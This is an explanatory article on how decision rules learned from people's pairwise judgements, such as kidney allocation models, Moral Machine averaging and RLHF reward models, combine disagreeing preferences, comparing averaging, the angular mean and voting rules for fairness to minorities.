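# Human-centred decision algorithms: readable rules and the representation of human values beyond averaging

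## What it means for a decision rule to be understood and to represent people

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns a description of a case into a decision or a ranking. To build some of these rules, researchers ask people to decide example cases, infer from the answers what those people care about, and write the result into a procedure that decides new cases. They have tried this for kidney transplants, the delivery of donated food and the training of AI language models. Such a rule is usually expected to be understandable to people and to represent them, including when they disagree. "Understand" and "represent" each have several meanings, and a rule can satisfy one meaning but not another.

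### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who could receive it. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has waited five years and has one dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited three years and has no dependents. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to make a similar choice in repeated sessions over two weeks. Their version also listed each patient's obesity level and expected working hours. The answers split 52.9% for A and 47.1% for B.

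Of three invented judges, Ruth cares most about years of life, Omar about time on the waiting list, and Lena about dependents. Real people differ in similar ways. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Some prioritised the patient with the most to gain, some the most urgent case, and some the patient whose survival would help the most other people. Most participants combined several such aims.

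Each recorded fact about a patient is a feature. A linear scoring rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and ranks the patients by the total. A person's preference weights are the weights that make such a rule match that person's judgements. With Ruth's weights, for instance, Patient B's total is 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3.

| | Weight per life-year gained | Weight per year waiting | Weight per dependent | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
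|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8% |
| Omar | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Lena | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 77% |

Hardly anyone could state such numbers if asked. Researchers therefore work backwards from pairwise comparisons, questions that show two options and ask which one should be chosen. The usual bridge between answers and weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of choosing x over y the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

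P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Ruth's rule puts A 2.5 points behind B, which gives the 8% in the table. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make a person's actual answers most probable. With a linear score this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

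If Ruth's weights all doubled, every ranking would stay the same, but her chance of choosing A would fall from 8% to under 1%. The weights therefore reflect both what a person puts first and how consistently their answers follow those priorities.

### Reading a rule, predicting it and changing it

Reading a rule means following how it works. Lipton's strictest version requires that a person can take the features and weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A looser version requires only that each part makes sense by itself. Ruth's three weights meet both requirements. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the strict version by limiting the depth of decision trees, which reach a result through a branching series of questions.

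A linear rule is not automatically easy to understand, though. Lipton points out that one with a great many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and that a weight's meaning, and even its sign, can change depending on which other features are included. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the rule also includes old age or weak immunity. Ruth's weights have a milder form of the problem. She gives 0.3 per life-year and 0.3 per dependent, but life-years decide nearly every case because patients can differ by 10 or 20 life-years and seldom by more than a few dependents. A reader who sees the weights without the range of the features will mistake them for equal concern.

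Predicting a rule means saying what it will output before seeing the output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) divides this into two tasks. In forward simulation, people see a case and guess the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and guess what the output would be if the input changed in a given way. For example, A wins by 3.7 to 2.8 under Omar's rule, but if B had waited five years instead of three, B would have scored 4.0 and won. Prediction does not require reading the rule. Someone who has watched Omar decide 50 cases might guess B's win correctly without ever seeing a weight.

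Being able to predict what a rule will do does not guarantee using it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separately measured how well people could predict a model's output, how willing they were to follow it when it was right, and how well they could correct its large mistakes. Participants' gains in prediction did not carry over to the other two measures. The paper argues that interpretability should be defined by what people can do with a model, rather than by the modeller's intuition.

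Knowing how to change a rule is a further skill. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how", and illustrates both with a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. A learner with a shallow grasp of the program can make the song start at 77, but needs a deeper grasp to fix the line that reads "1 bottles", because that means rearranging the program.

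The kidney rule allows the same comparison. Suppose the hospital uses Ruth's weights and a committee decides that A should have won. It could give A the kidney by either raising the weight on dependents above 2.8 or cutting the weight on life-years below 0.05. But the two edits apply different trade-offs to every later case. The first makes one dependent worth more than nine years of life. The second makes a year on the waiting list worth more than two years of life, up from a third of a year. A committee that can find an edit but cannot foresee these side effects has only the shallow kind of know-how.

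Much of the literature on explaining algorithms is about what one affected person can do about one decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate recourse from contestability. Recourse means helping the person change their own features, on the assumption that the decision is correct, for example by paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. Contestability means looking for evidence to overturn a decision suspected to be wrong. If Omar's rule is in force and B has waited five years but the file records three, B has grounds to contest, and correcting the file reverses the result. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision makers to their own standards and deliberately set aside disputes about those standards. Ruth, Omar and Lena disagree about the standards themselves, so correcting a patient's file cannot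 settle their dispute. This is why the ability to change the weights matters so much for rules of this kind.

### Three ways to be represented

A personal model is a decision rule that stands for one person's judgement. In the sense that is easiest to measure, it represents that person if it chooses as they would. Researchers test this by fitting the model to some of the person's answers and counting how many of the remaining answers it predicts correctly.

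A rule can do well by that measure and still differ from how the person decides. Suppose Lena cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. She is using an editing rule, which simplifies a feature before she weighs it. If every patient in the survey has either no dependents or one, a linear rule that counts each dependent makes the same predictions as her method. But when one patient has four dependents and another has one, the linear rule gives the first a 4.5-point lead, while Lena sees no difference. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models with editing rules for this reason, and reports that models with similar accuracy can give different accounts of how the same person decides.

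Even correct weights can hide differences in people's reasons. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants counted waiting time because they saw it as a sign of urgent need, some because it measured how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. All of them might give each year of waiting the same weight, yet they would disagree about a patient who has waited seven years and is in no immediate danger.

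Influence is also a separate matter. Ruth's personal model could be perfect and faithful to her reasons, and she could still lose every decision to Omar and Lena. The natural remedy is proportionality: a group that forms a given share of the people should get its way in at least that share of cases. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for rankings. It requires that, on average over many rankings, the proportion of pairs of options that the collective rule orders as a group would is at least the group's share of the population. Ruth is one of three people, so the rule must agree with her on at least a third of the pairs, on average.

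That is a modest entitlement, which protects Ruth only from being shut out. When cases vary evenly in all directions, a rule whose weights are unrelated to hers would still agree with her on about half the pairs. Agreement would fall below a third only if the rule went fairly strongly against her views.

### Where averaging comes in

Preferences can be averaged at four different points, though people often speak of averaging as one operation. The choice of point changes which patient gets the kidney.

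Researchers can fit a single model, called a pooled model, to many people's judgements at once without recording who gave which. If Ruth, Omar and Lena each judge the two patients many times, A receives about 52% of all the answers, so a pooled model would score A and B as nearly tied, although none of the three thinks they are. The survey behind *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) asked people to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and the researchers estimated one set of scores from all the answers together. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that this method assumes people's preferences are similar enough for one set of scores, when the answers in that survey varied greatly.

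Pooling is also the standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI model towards a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a question about a quarrel with a neighbour, one blunt and one cautious, and 60 prefer the blunt one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the blunt reply earns a reward about 0.4 points higher, and training makes replies like it more likely. The 40 people who disagreed only make the difference in reward smaller. Baharav and colleagues observe that pooling uses the least information about individuals of the common approaches.

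A second method, parameter averaging, keeps a personal model for each person and takes the mean of their preference weights. For the three judges it gives roughly 0.13 per life-year, 0.27 per year waiting and 0.67 per dependent, so B wins by 3.47 to 3.33. Two of the three judges favour A, but B wins because Ruth's weights put it ahead by 2.5 points, while Omar's and Lena's put A ahead by only 0.9 and 1.2. Scaling all three lists of weights to the same overall length, a common precaution, does not change the result here. With other groups, the same method can override a minority almost every time.

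Another option is to delay averaging until there is a decision to make. In virtual democracy, each person's model votes on every new case on that person's behalf. Patient A then beats Patient B by two votes to one. Choosing among more than two patients requires a voting rule, often the Borda count, which adds up the points each option earns for its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose a third patient, C, would gain 15 years, has waited four years and has two dependents. With three patients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

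| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | B | C | A |
| Omar | A | C | B |
| Lena | C | A | B |

C wins with four points, ahead of A with three and B with two. Each judge has a different favourite, and C wins because nobody ranks C last. The final order of C, A, B matches Lena's ranking on all three pairs, Omar's on two and Ruth's on one (C above A), so Ruth gets a third of the pairs, equal to her share as one of three judges.

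The remaining kind of averaging happens within one person's answers. On the full version of the A and B pair, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time on average. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated questions around 6–20% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model treats these changes as chance variation around one fixed set of weights.

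Suppose Lena chooses A in three sessions and then B in two. A model fitted to those answers gives her a 60% chance of choosing A. If she was tired in the last two sessions, averaging all five answers is reasonable. If she had come to believe that dependents should not count, the model describes a compromise between her old view and her new one that she never held. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier view, the later one or some average. They answer that it depends on why the person changed, but a record of choices does not include the reason.

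### Which evidence bears on which question

Mathematical results are best suited to questions about influence. Given a set of preference weights, a proof can show that one way of combining them guarantees each group its share and another does not. Because the proof assumes the weights, it cannot show whether anyone actually thinks in weights.

Tests on datasets can measure how much accuracy a readable rule loses. Recorded choices like those from Boerstler and colleagues show how well a model of one person predicts that person's choices. They give only indirect evidence about the person's reasons, when two models that fit the old answers equally well disagree about a new case and someone goes back to ask. People can state their reasons directly in interviews, but these cover a few dozen people at most, and a person's account of their own thinking may not match how they choose.

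Testing whether people can predict a rule's decisions, catch its errors or adjust it requires experiments with users. These experiments usually last an hour or less and involve volunteers who have nothing at stake. Only cases from the field can show whether a committee that understands its rule also has the power to change it, and whether people who lose out in a ranking continue to accept it.

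## Mathematical results on combining personal models

Parameter averaging gave the kidney to Patient B although two of the three judges would have chosen A. One such case proves little, since every rule sometimes disappoints somebody. How often each group loses over many cases matters more, as does whether another way of combining the same weights would treat the groups more evenly. Mathematicians and computer scientists can answer both questions exactly if they make some strong assumptions about the people and the cases.

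### Averaging a million respondents

The largest application of parameter averaging used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A session has 13 such dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a decision procedure from 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people.

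They described each outcome by 23 features. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as girls, male executives, female doctors and dogs. They then fitted weights to each respondent's choices with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry that replaces the logistic function with the bell curve:

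P(x over y) = Φ(score of x − score of y)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A lead of one point gives a probability of 84%, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry. The measure of fit has a single peak, which makes finding the best-fitting weights fast enough to repeat 1.3 million times.

Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged all the respondents' lists of weights in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate a million personal models. Since the scores are linear, an outcome's score under the mean weights equals the average of its scores under the respondents' own weights. The car would choose the outcome with the highest average score.

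They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after this step. Suppose a voting rule counts votes generated by the averaged model. If the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, the option with the highest average score will win or tie for first place. But because the votes come from the averaged model, they do not reflect any disagreement that averaging removed.

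Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging had changed by comparing the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the respondents' separate models. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods gave the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. The respondents' own choices in those dilemmas were unknown, so these figures measure only how well the average reproduces a vote among fitted models. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so a method that always overruled minorities could score just as well on this test.

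### Agreement as an angle

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. Their analysis treats each person's list of weights as an arrow, with one coordinate for each feature. Only the arrow's direction affects rankings, since doubling every weight changes only its length. The angle between two people's arrows measures how far their priorities differ. At 0° they rank everything the same way, and at 180° their rankings are reversed.

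The two-feature case shows how the angle translates into a number of disagreements. A person prefers x to y when their weights, applied to the difference x − y, give a positive total, which happens when the difference points within 90° of the person's arrow. The line through the origin at right angles to the arrow therefore separates the differences that favour x from those that favour y.

A second person, whose arrow lies at an angle φ to the first, has a dividing line turned by the same φ. The two people disagree about the differences that fall between the two lines. These fill two opposite wedges, each φ wide, which together take up 2φ of the full 360°. If differences are equally likely to point in every direction, it follows that:

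share of pairs on which two people agree = 1 − φ/180°

The formula stays the same with more features, because two arrows always lie in a common plane and only the part of a difference in that plane affects either person's score.

Ruth's and Omar's weights from the kidney example are about 61° apart, so the formula predicts agreement on 66% of pairs. If life-years are measured in decades, Ruth's weight on them becomes 3 and Omar's 0.5. The angle then shrinks to 48° and the predicted agreement rises to 73%, even though neither person changes any decisions. The formula is valid only in units that make the distribution of cases spherically symmetric, meaning that the probability of a case depends on its distance from the centre and not on its direction. An analyst therefore has to put the features on a common scale before comparing angles.

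### What a 30% minority wins

Suppose 70% of people share one list of weights and 30% share another, both scaled to length 1. Feffer and colleagues use this simplification, which no real group fits, to isolate the effect of averaging. They count only disputed pairs, those that the two groups would order differently.

The averaged arrow lies between the groups' arrows. Call its angle from the majority's arrow δ. It departs from the majority's view on δ/180° of all pairs, and it does so only where the minority disagrees with the majority. Since the groups dispute φ/180° of all pairs, the minority wins δ/φ of the disputes. Trigonometry supplies δ:

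tan δ = 0.3 sin φ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos φ)

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Angle of the average from the majority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 19° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority never gets its 30%, and it falls further behind as the groups move apart, because the opposing parts of their arrows cancel. At 150°, most of the minority's arrow points against the majority's and shortens it, which has no effect on rankings. Only the small sideways part turns the average. At 180° there is no sideways part, so subtracting 0.3 from 0.7 leaves a shorter arrow in exactly the majority's direction, and even a 49% minority would get nothing.

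### When groups report strategically

The results so far assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues next model reporting as a game in which each group wants the average to be as close as possible to its true weights. The majority has the advantage because, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true weights.

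When the groups' true arrows are 90° apart, honest reports give the minority 26% of disputes. If the majority instead reports an arrow turned about 25° from its true one, away from the minority, the sideways parts of the two reports cancel. The average then matches the majority's true weights, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority cannot improve on this, because the sideways part of its honest report is already as large as possible.

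Such a pair of reports, in which neither group can gain by changing its own, is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. For a minority that makes up a fraction α of the population, Feffer and colleagues prove that one exists only when

angle between the groups < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority. Below the limit, the majority wins every dispute in equilibrium. Above it, at least one group always has a reason to revise its report, so the reports never settle. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not conspire for this to happen, since individuals who know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups have the same incentives as the groups.

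How much exaggeration matters depends on who is reporting. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered 13 questions about imaginary accidents and had little to gain from exaggerating. A few dozen representatives whose organisations compete for the same donations would have more reason to exaggerate, although they would have to do so through their answers to comparisons rather than by writing down weights directly.

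Medians are the usual remedy for exaggeration, because making an extreme report more extreme does not change the median. Taking the median of each weight separately prevents any one person from gaining by a false report, but it does not stop a group from gaining by acting together. If people form two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to everyone's arrow, does not in general prevent individual manipulation.

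Choosing one person at random and adopting that person's weights removes the incentive to lie and gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of prevailing. Economists have long considered this too dependent on luck for important decisions. If the draw happens once, one person's priorities apply to everyone from then on. A fresh draw for each case would even out the results over time but leave no fixed rule for anyone to read.

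### The angular mean

A fixed list of weights can do better than the ordinary mean. Baharav and colleagues (2026) prove this for the angular mean, which is the arrow θ that minimises

(share of group 1) × (angle from θ to group 1)² + (share of group 2) × (angle from θ to group 2)² + …

The ordinary mean, once scaled to length 1, minimises the same sum with straight-line distances in place of angles. As a group's angle from the collective arrow grows from 150° to 180°, the squared straight-line distance rises by only 7%, while the squared angle rises by 44%. Under the ordinary mean, a group whose view is directly opposite the collective arrow therefore adds little more to the sum than one whose view is nearly opposite.

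For the 70% and 30% groups, let φ be the angle between their arrows and δ the angle between the collective arrow and the majority's. The weighted sum of squared angles is 0.7δ² + 0.3(φ − δ)², which is smallest at δ = 0.3φ. The minority therefore wins δ/φ = 30% of disputes, whether φ is 90°, 120° or 150°.

When the two groups' arrows point in opposite directions (180°), the minority still wins 30%, but the solution is no longer unique and looks odd. Suppose 70% of a committee wants donated food to go to nearby pantries, 30% wants it to go to distant ones, and nobody cares how large a pantry is. With only these two features, the angular mean lies 54° from the majority's arrow, giving nearness a weight of 0.59 and size a weight of 0.81. An arbitrary tie-break determines whether size counts for or against a pantry. The minority gets its share because size, which nobody values, sometimes outweighs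 distance. Committee members could read every number in this rule, but nothing they value would explain why size has the largest weight.

### The guarantee and its proof

By the general theorem, a group that makes up a share α of the population lies within (1 − α) × 180° of the angular mean, whatever the number of groups and features. It follows from the agreement formula that the collective rule orders at least a share α of pairs as the group would. A 30% group, for example, is at most 126° from the mean.

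The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the angular mean lay 140° from a 30% group. A circle passes through the group's arrow and the collective arrow, and we can turn the collective arrow 108° along it, away from the group. The collective arrow then passes the point directly opposite the group and stops 112° from the group on the other side. The angle between them has fallen from 140° to 112°, so the group's term in the sum falls.

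Other groups' terms may rise, but two facts limit the increase. On a sphere, the third side of a triangle is at most as long as in a flat triangle with the same two sides and the same angle between them, so trigonometry gives an upper limit for each new angle. And because the original arrow minimised the sum, the pulls of all the groups on it were in balance, which removes the terms that depend on where each group lies. The remaining bound on the change in the sum depends only on the one group's share and its angle, and it is negative whenever that angle exceeds 126°. The turned arrow would then have a smaller sum than the minimum, which is impossible. Mathematicians already knew the two-dimensional version of this property; Baharav and colleagues extend it to any number of features.

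The guarantee is weaker than the two-group example suggests, because it also counts pairs on which the groups agree. At 120°, the ordinary average agrees with the 30% minority on 47% of all pairs, which is above its 30% share, but the minority wins only 21% of disputes. Agreement falls below 30% only when the groups are more than about 146° apart. Baharav and colleagues also test a stricter measure that counts only disputed pairs, but only for two groups.

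The theorem also assumes spherical symmetry, which Baharav and colleagues consider natural in many settings. Their example, percentiles of independent features, does not quite satisfy the assumption, because two independent percentiles spread cases evenly over a square, which extends further towards its corners than towards its sides. Correlated features depart from the assumption more seriously. At the extreme, when all cases lie along one line, any fixed linear rule must order them in one direction or the other, so one of two opposed groups loses every pair. In simulations with less extreme departures from symmetry, the angular mean still gave everyone their entitlement.

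No formula gives the angular mean directly, so a computer has to search for it, usually starting from the ordinary mean, and in difficult cases the search may not find the best answer. Small errors do little harm, since a rule 5° away from the true angular mean reduces agreement with any group by at most 5/180 of all pairs, or just under 3 percentage points. Anyone can still apply the resulting weights by hand, but people must trust the search because they can't check its result with a calculator as they could an ordinary average.

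The angular mean does not prevent strategic reporting either. Suppose two groups' true positions are 90° apart. If a 30% minority claims to be 150° from the majority, the collective arrow moves from 27° to 45° away from the majority, and the minority wins half the disputes instead of 30%. The majority can exaggerate too. Baharav and colleagues assume that everyone's true weights are known, so their guarantee does not cover strategic reporting.

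### Tests on three datasets

Whether these results matter in practice depends on how much people's weights differ. Baharav and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of personal models: 19 people who judged recipients for a food charity, the 404 participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, and 137 countries from the Moral Machine. For each set, they simulated 2,000 batches of ten cases and found the person or country with the lowest agreement relative to their entitlement.

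On the original data, the choice of method made almost no difference. The ordinary mean and the angular mean were at most 1.2° apart in every dataset. Even the worst-served participant agreed with the collective rule on about 58% of pairs in the food data and a third in the kidney data, far above entitlements of 1 in 19 and 1 in 404. Baharav and colleagues prove that the two means must be close when everyone's weights point in similar directions.

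The Moral Machine result deserves the least weight because each of its 137 "voters" is a pooled model of all the responses from one country, which removes the disagreement within that country. The countries' weights lay only 21° apart on average, but this is evidence about national averages. The kidney and food models describe individuals, whose weights lay 57° and 62° apart on average.

To create sharper conflicts, the researchers reduced each dataset to the two features that spread people's arrows most widely. For the kidney data, these were a history of alcoholism and a criminal record. The table gives the lowest agreement of any participant as a multiple of that participant's entitlement, so a value below 1 is a violation.

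| Two-feature data | Ordinary mean | Angular mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Kidney | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only the angular mean met the requirement in all three. It scored 3.3 on the kidney data because the worst-served participant agreed with it on about 0.8% of pairs, roughly 3.3 times the 0.25% to which one person in 404 is entitled. That participant's priorities were still almost directly opposite to the collective rule. Under the ordinary mean, the worst-served participant agreed on less than 0.1% of pairs, so one person with unusual views can expect very little from either method.

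The calculation also treats each participant as a separate group. If 120 of the 404 participants had identical weights, under the theorem they would be guaranteed 30% of pairs, but weights fitted to different people's answers never match exactly. If 120 people have similar but not identical weights, the definition guarantees each of them only 1/404 of pairs. It doesn't specify how similar people must be to count as a group.

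In a harder test, Baharav and colleagues drew small samples of participants from the two-feature data and kept only the samples with widely scattered arrows. Scores for the angular mean rose roughly in proportion to the number of people in the sample, so the worst-served person's share of pairs stayed fairly steady as the entitlement shrank. Scores for the ordinary mean and the geometric median stayed close to 1 and often fell below it. Averaging can therefore fail badly with weights fitted to real people's answers, but the researchers had to discard most features and select the samples to produce this failure.

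### Voting on each decision

Virtual democracy needs no collective weights because the personal models vote on every case. But their predictions are sometimes wrong, and a voting rule can magnify the errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. Their motivating example was the food charity, whose models predicted about 90% of people's comparisons correctly.

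The results assume that each model produces a scrambled version of its owner's true ranking. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a predicted ranking by the same factor below 1, so a model often swaps neighbouring options and rarely moves an option from top to bottom.

Under this assumption, the Borda count is robust to prediction errors. If one option's true average rank is far enough above another's, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Errors move an option up a place or two in some rankings and down in others, and these shifts largely cancel when summed over many voters. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals at the three lowest noise levels. At higher levels, reversals became rarer as the gap in scores grew.

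They prove the opposite for a large family of majority-based rules. These rules compare options two at a time and, whenever the majority verdicts form a consistent order, return that order. Suppose ten pantries could receive a donation, and 55% of voters rank pantry P first and Q second, while the other 45% rank Q first and P last. A majority prefers P to Q. Now suppose the models swap neighbouring options 10% of the time. In the larger group P and Q are neighbours, so P's support drops to 49.5% of all voters. In the smaller group they are nine places apart, so the models almost never swap them. The errors therefore favour Q, which wins, and adding more voters makes this wrong result more certain.

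The Borda count gives Q an average of 8.45 points and P only 4.95, a gap that small errors cannot close. Q would also have won with perfect predictions, although it was not the majority's choice. Robustness here means that a rule's result stays the same despite small prediction errors, and people may still disagree about whether that result is right. Kahng and colleagues caution that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because the rules measure an option's lead in different ways.

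The Borda count does not guarantee proportionality either. In simulations with two groups, Baharav and colleagues found that its result almost entirely reflected the majority's view as the angle between the groups approached 180°. On the two-feature datasets it scored 1.7 for food, 11 for kidneys and 4.5 for the Moral Machine, better than the angular mean on two of the three. In the samples with widely scattered arrows it did no better than the ordinary mean.

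Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, adds a guarantee of proportional representation. It gives first place to the Borda winner, reduces each group's voting weight according to how much that group contributed to the winner's score, and repeats this for each later place. If 70% and 30% of voters hold opposite views, the majority's favourite comes first. This reduces the majority's weight, so the minority's favourite appears a few places later.

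The guarantee covers every batch of cases, not only the long-run average. Ten cases form 45 pairs, and a group making up 30% of the population will agree with the final ranking on at least 13 of them. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule can protect every group in this way. For some populations, at least one group's average agreement falls below its entitlement, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. On the two-feature kidney data, Proportional Sequential Borda scored 76, compared with 3.3 for the angular mean, so the worst-served participant agreed with the ranking on about 19% of pairs.

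This improvement requires giving up the readable rule. The resulting ranking may not match any list of weights, and the trade-off between two features can change from one batch to the next. A pantry manager could follow the steps afterwards and see why the pantry came fourth. But no one could say in advance how much a longer wait makes up for a greater distance, because the answer depends on which other pantries are in the batch and how much weight each group has left. A committee that wants to change the policy can only alter the personal models or the voting procedure, because there is no collective weight to edit.

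### Majorities on reasons and on verdicts

Combining people's weights is different from combining their decisions, and this difference predates all of these algorithms. Suppose a hospital gives a patient priority only if the case is urgent and the transplant is likely to succeed. Ruth, Omar and Lena accept this policy and each judge the same patient.

| | Urgent? | Likely to succeed? | Priority? |
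|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for priority and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, treat all people equally, handle every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.

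The same gap appears with weights. In the original kidney case, the judges' median weights are 0.05 per life-year, 0.1 per year waiting and 0.3 per dependent. For each weight, no majority wants a higher value and no majority wants a lower one. With these weights, patients A and B tie at 1.3 points each. If B stood to gain 21 years instead of 20, B would win by 1.35 to 1.3, even though Omar and Lena would both still choose A. A hospital that combines weights can explain every decision by one policy but must sometimes overrule most of the judges, whereas a hospital that combines verdicts follows most of the judges in each case but may have no consistent policy to explain.

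Kenneth Arrow proved a related limit for rankings in 1951. With three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into a collective one can accept all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count fails the condition about pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two voters, one ranking five options x, u, v, y, w and the other y, w, x, u, v. The Borda winner is x, but if u and v drop out, y wins, although neither voter has changed their mind about x and y. A fixed list of collective weights would never reverse x and y like this. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it because the weights contain more information than rankings do.

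### How well anyone knows the weights

The weights fitted to each person may not be reliable. In simulations with ten features and 20 voters, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted each personal model to 30 comparisons. The fitted models elected the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time, falling to 74.6% with 20 features. Moral Machine respondents answered only about 14 comparisons each, too few to determine 23 weights, so different sets of weights could fit the same person's answers. Averaging across a million people can cancel random errors, but it cannot establish the angle between any two people's weight vectors, which the fairness results depend on. The guarantee for the angular mean tolerates a small error in the final combined vector, but it protects people according to their fitted weights, which may misrepresent them.

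The proofs also count all pairs equally. A group could receive its full 30% in disputes it hardly cares about and lose the ones it considers vital. The mismatch is more serious with kidneys, since only the top-ranked patient receives the organ. A minority gains nothing from agreeing with the order of the other nine patients if its first choice never comes first. Baharav and colleagues leave decisions other than ranking to future work.

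Every method here starts from features that the respondents did not choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's features are contentious, since they include gender and profession but omit the probability and severity of harm. Respondents who thought a victim's profession should never count could express this only through choices that gave profession a weight near zero, and averaging would then combine that weight with those of people who favoured doctors and executives. Someone who refused to compare the victims at all would have no personal model to include in the average.

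## Mathematical results on training one model from everyone's judgements

Developers who use RLHF usually fit a single reward model to all the raters' pooled judgements, rather than a separate model for each person. The reward model gives every answer a score. When raters disagree, the fitting process determines how their judgements are combined into that score, even though nobody chose the method of combining them.

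### From many raters to one score

In the earlier example of a quarrel with a neighbour, 60 of 100 people prefer the blunt reply and 40 the cautious one. Suppose each person's utility for a reply, meaning how much they value it, runs from 0 to 1. The 60 value the blunt reply at 0.5 and the cautious one at 0. The 40 value the cautious reply at 1 and the blunt one at 0. The cautious reply then has the higher average utility, 0.4 against 0.3.

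However, raters report choices, not utilities. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by the difference in utility times a choice sharpness β.

| Choice sharpness β | The 60 choose blunt | The 40 choose blunt | All choices for blunt | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 26.9% | 48.1% | Cautious |
| 10 | 99.3% | under 0.01% | 59.6% | Blunt |

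The learned order flips at a sharpness of about 2.6, although nobody's values change. When choices are noisy, people choose less consistently between things they care less about, so their consistency gives some indication of how much they care. When choices are sharp enough, preferences of 0.5 and 1 both produce near-certain choices, and the data no longer show that the 40 care twice as much. A model trained on pooled judgements therefore may not learn even the average of what people value.

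With more than two answers, the pooled model reproduces a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer from the set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

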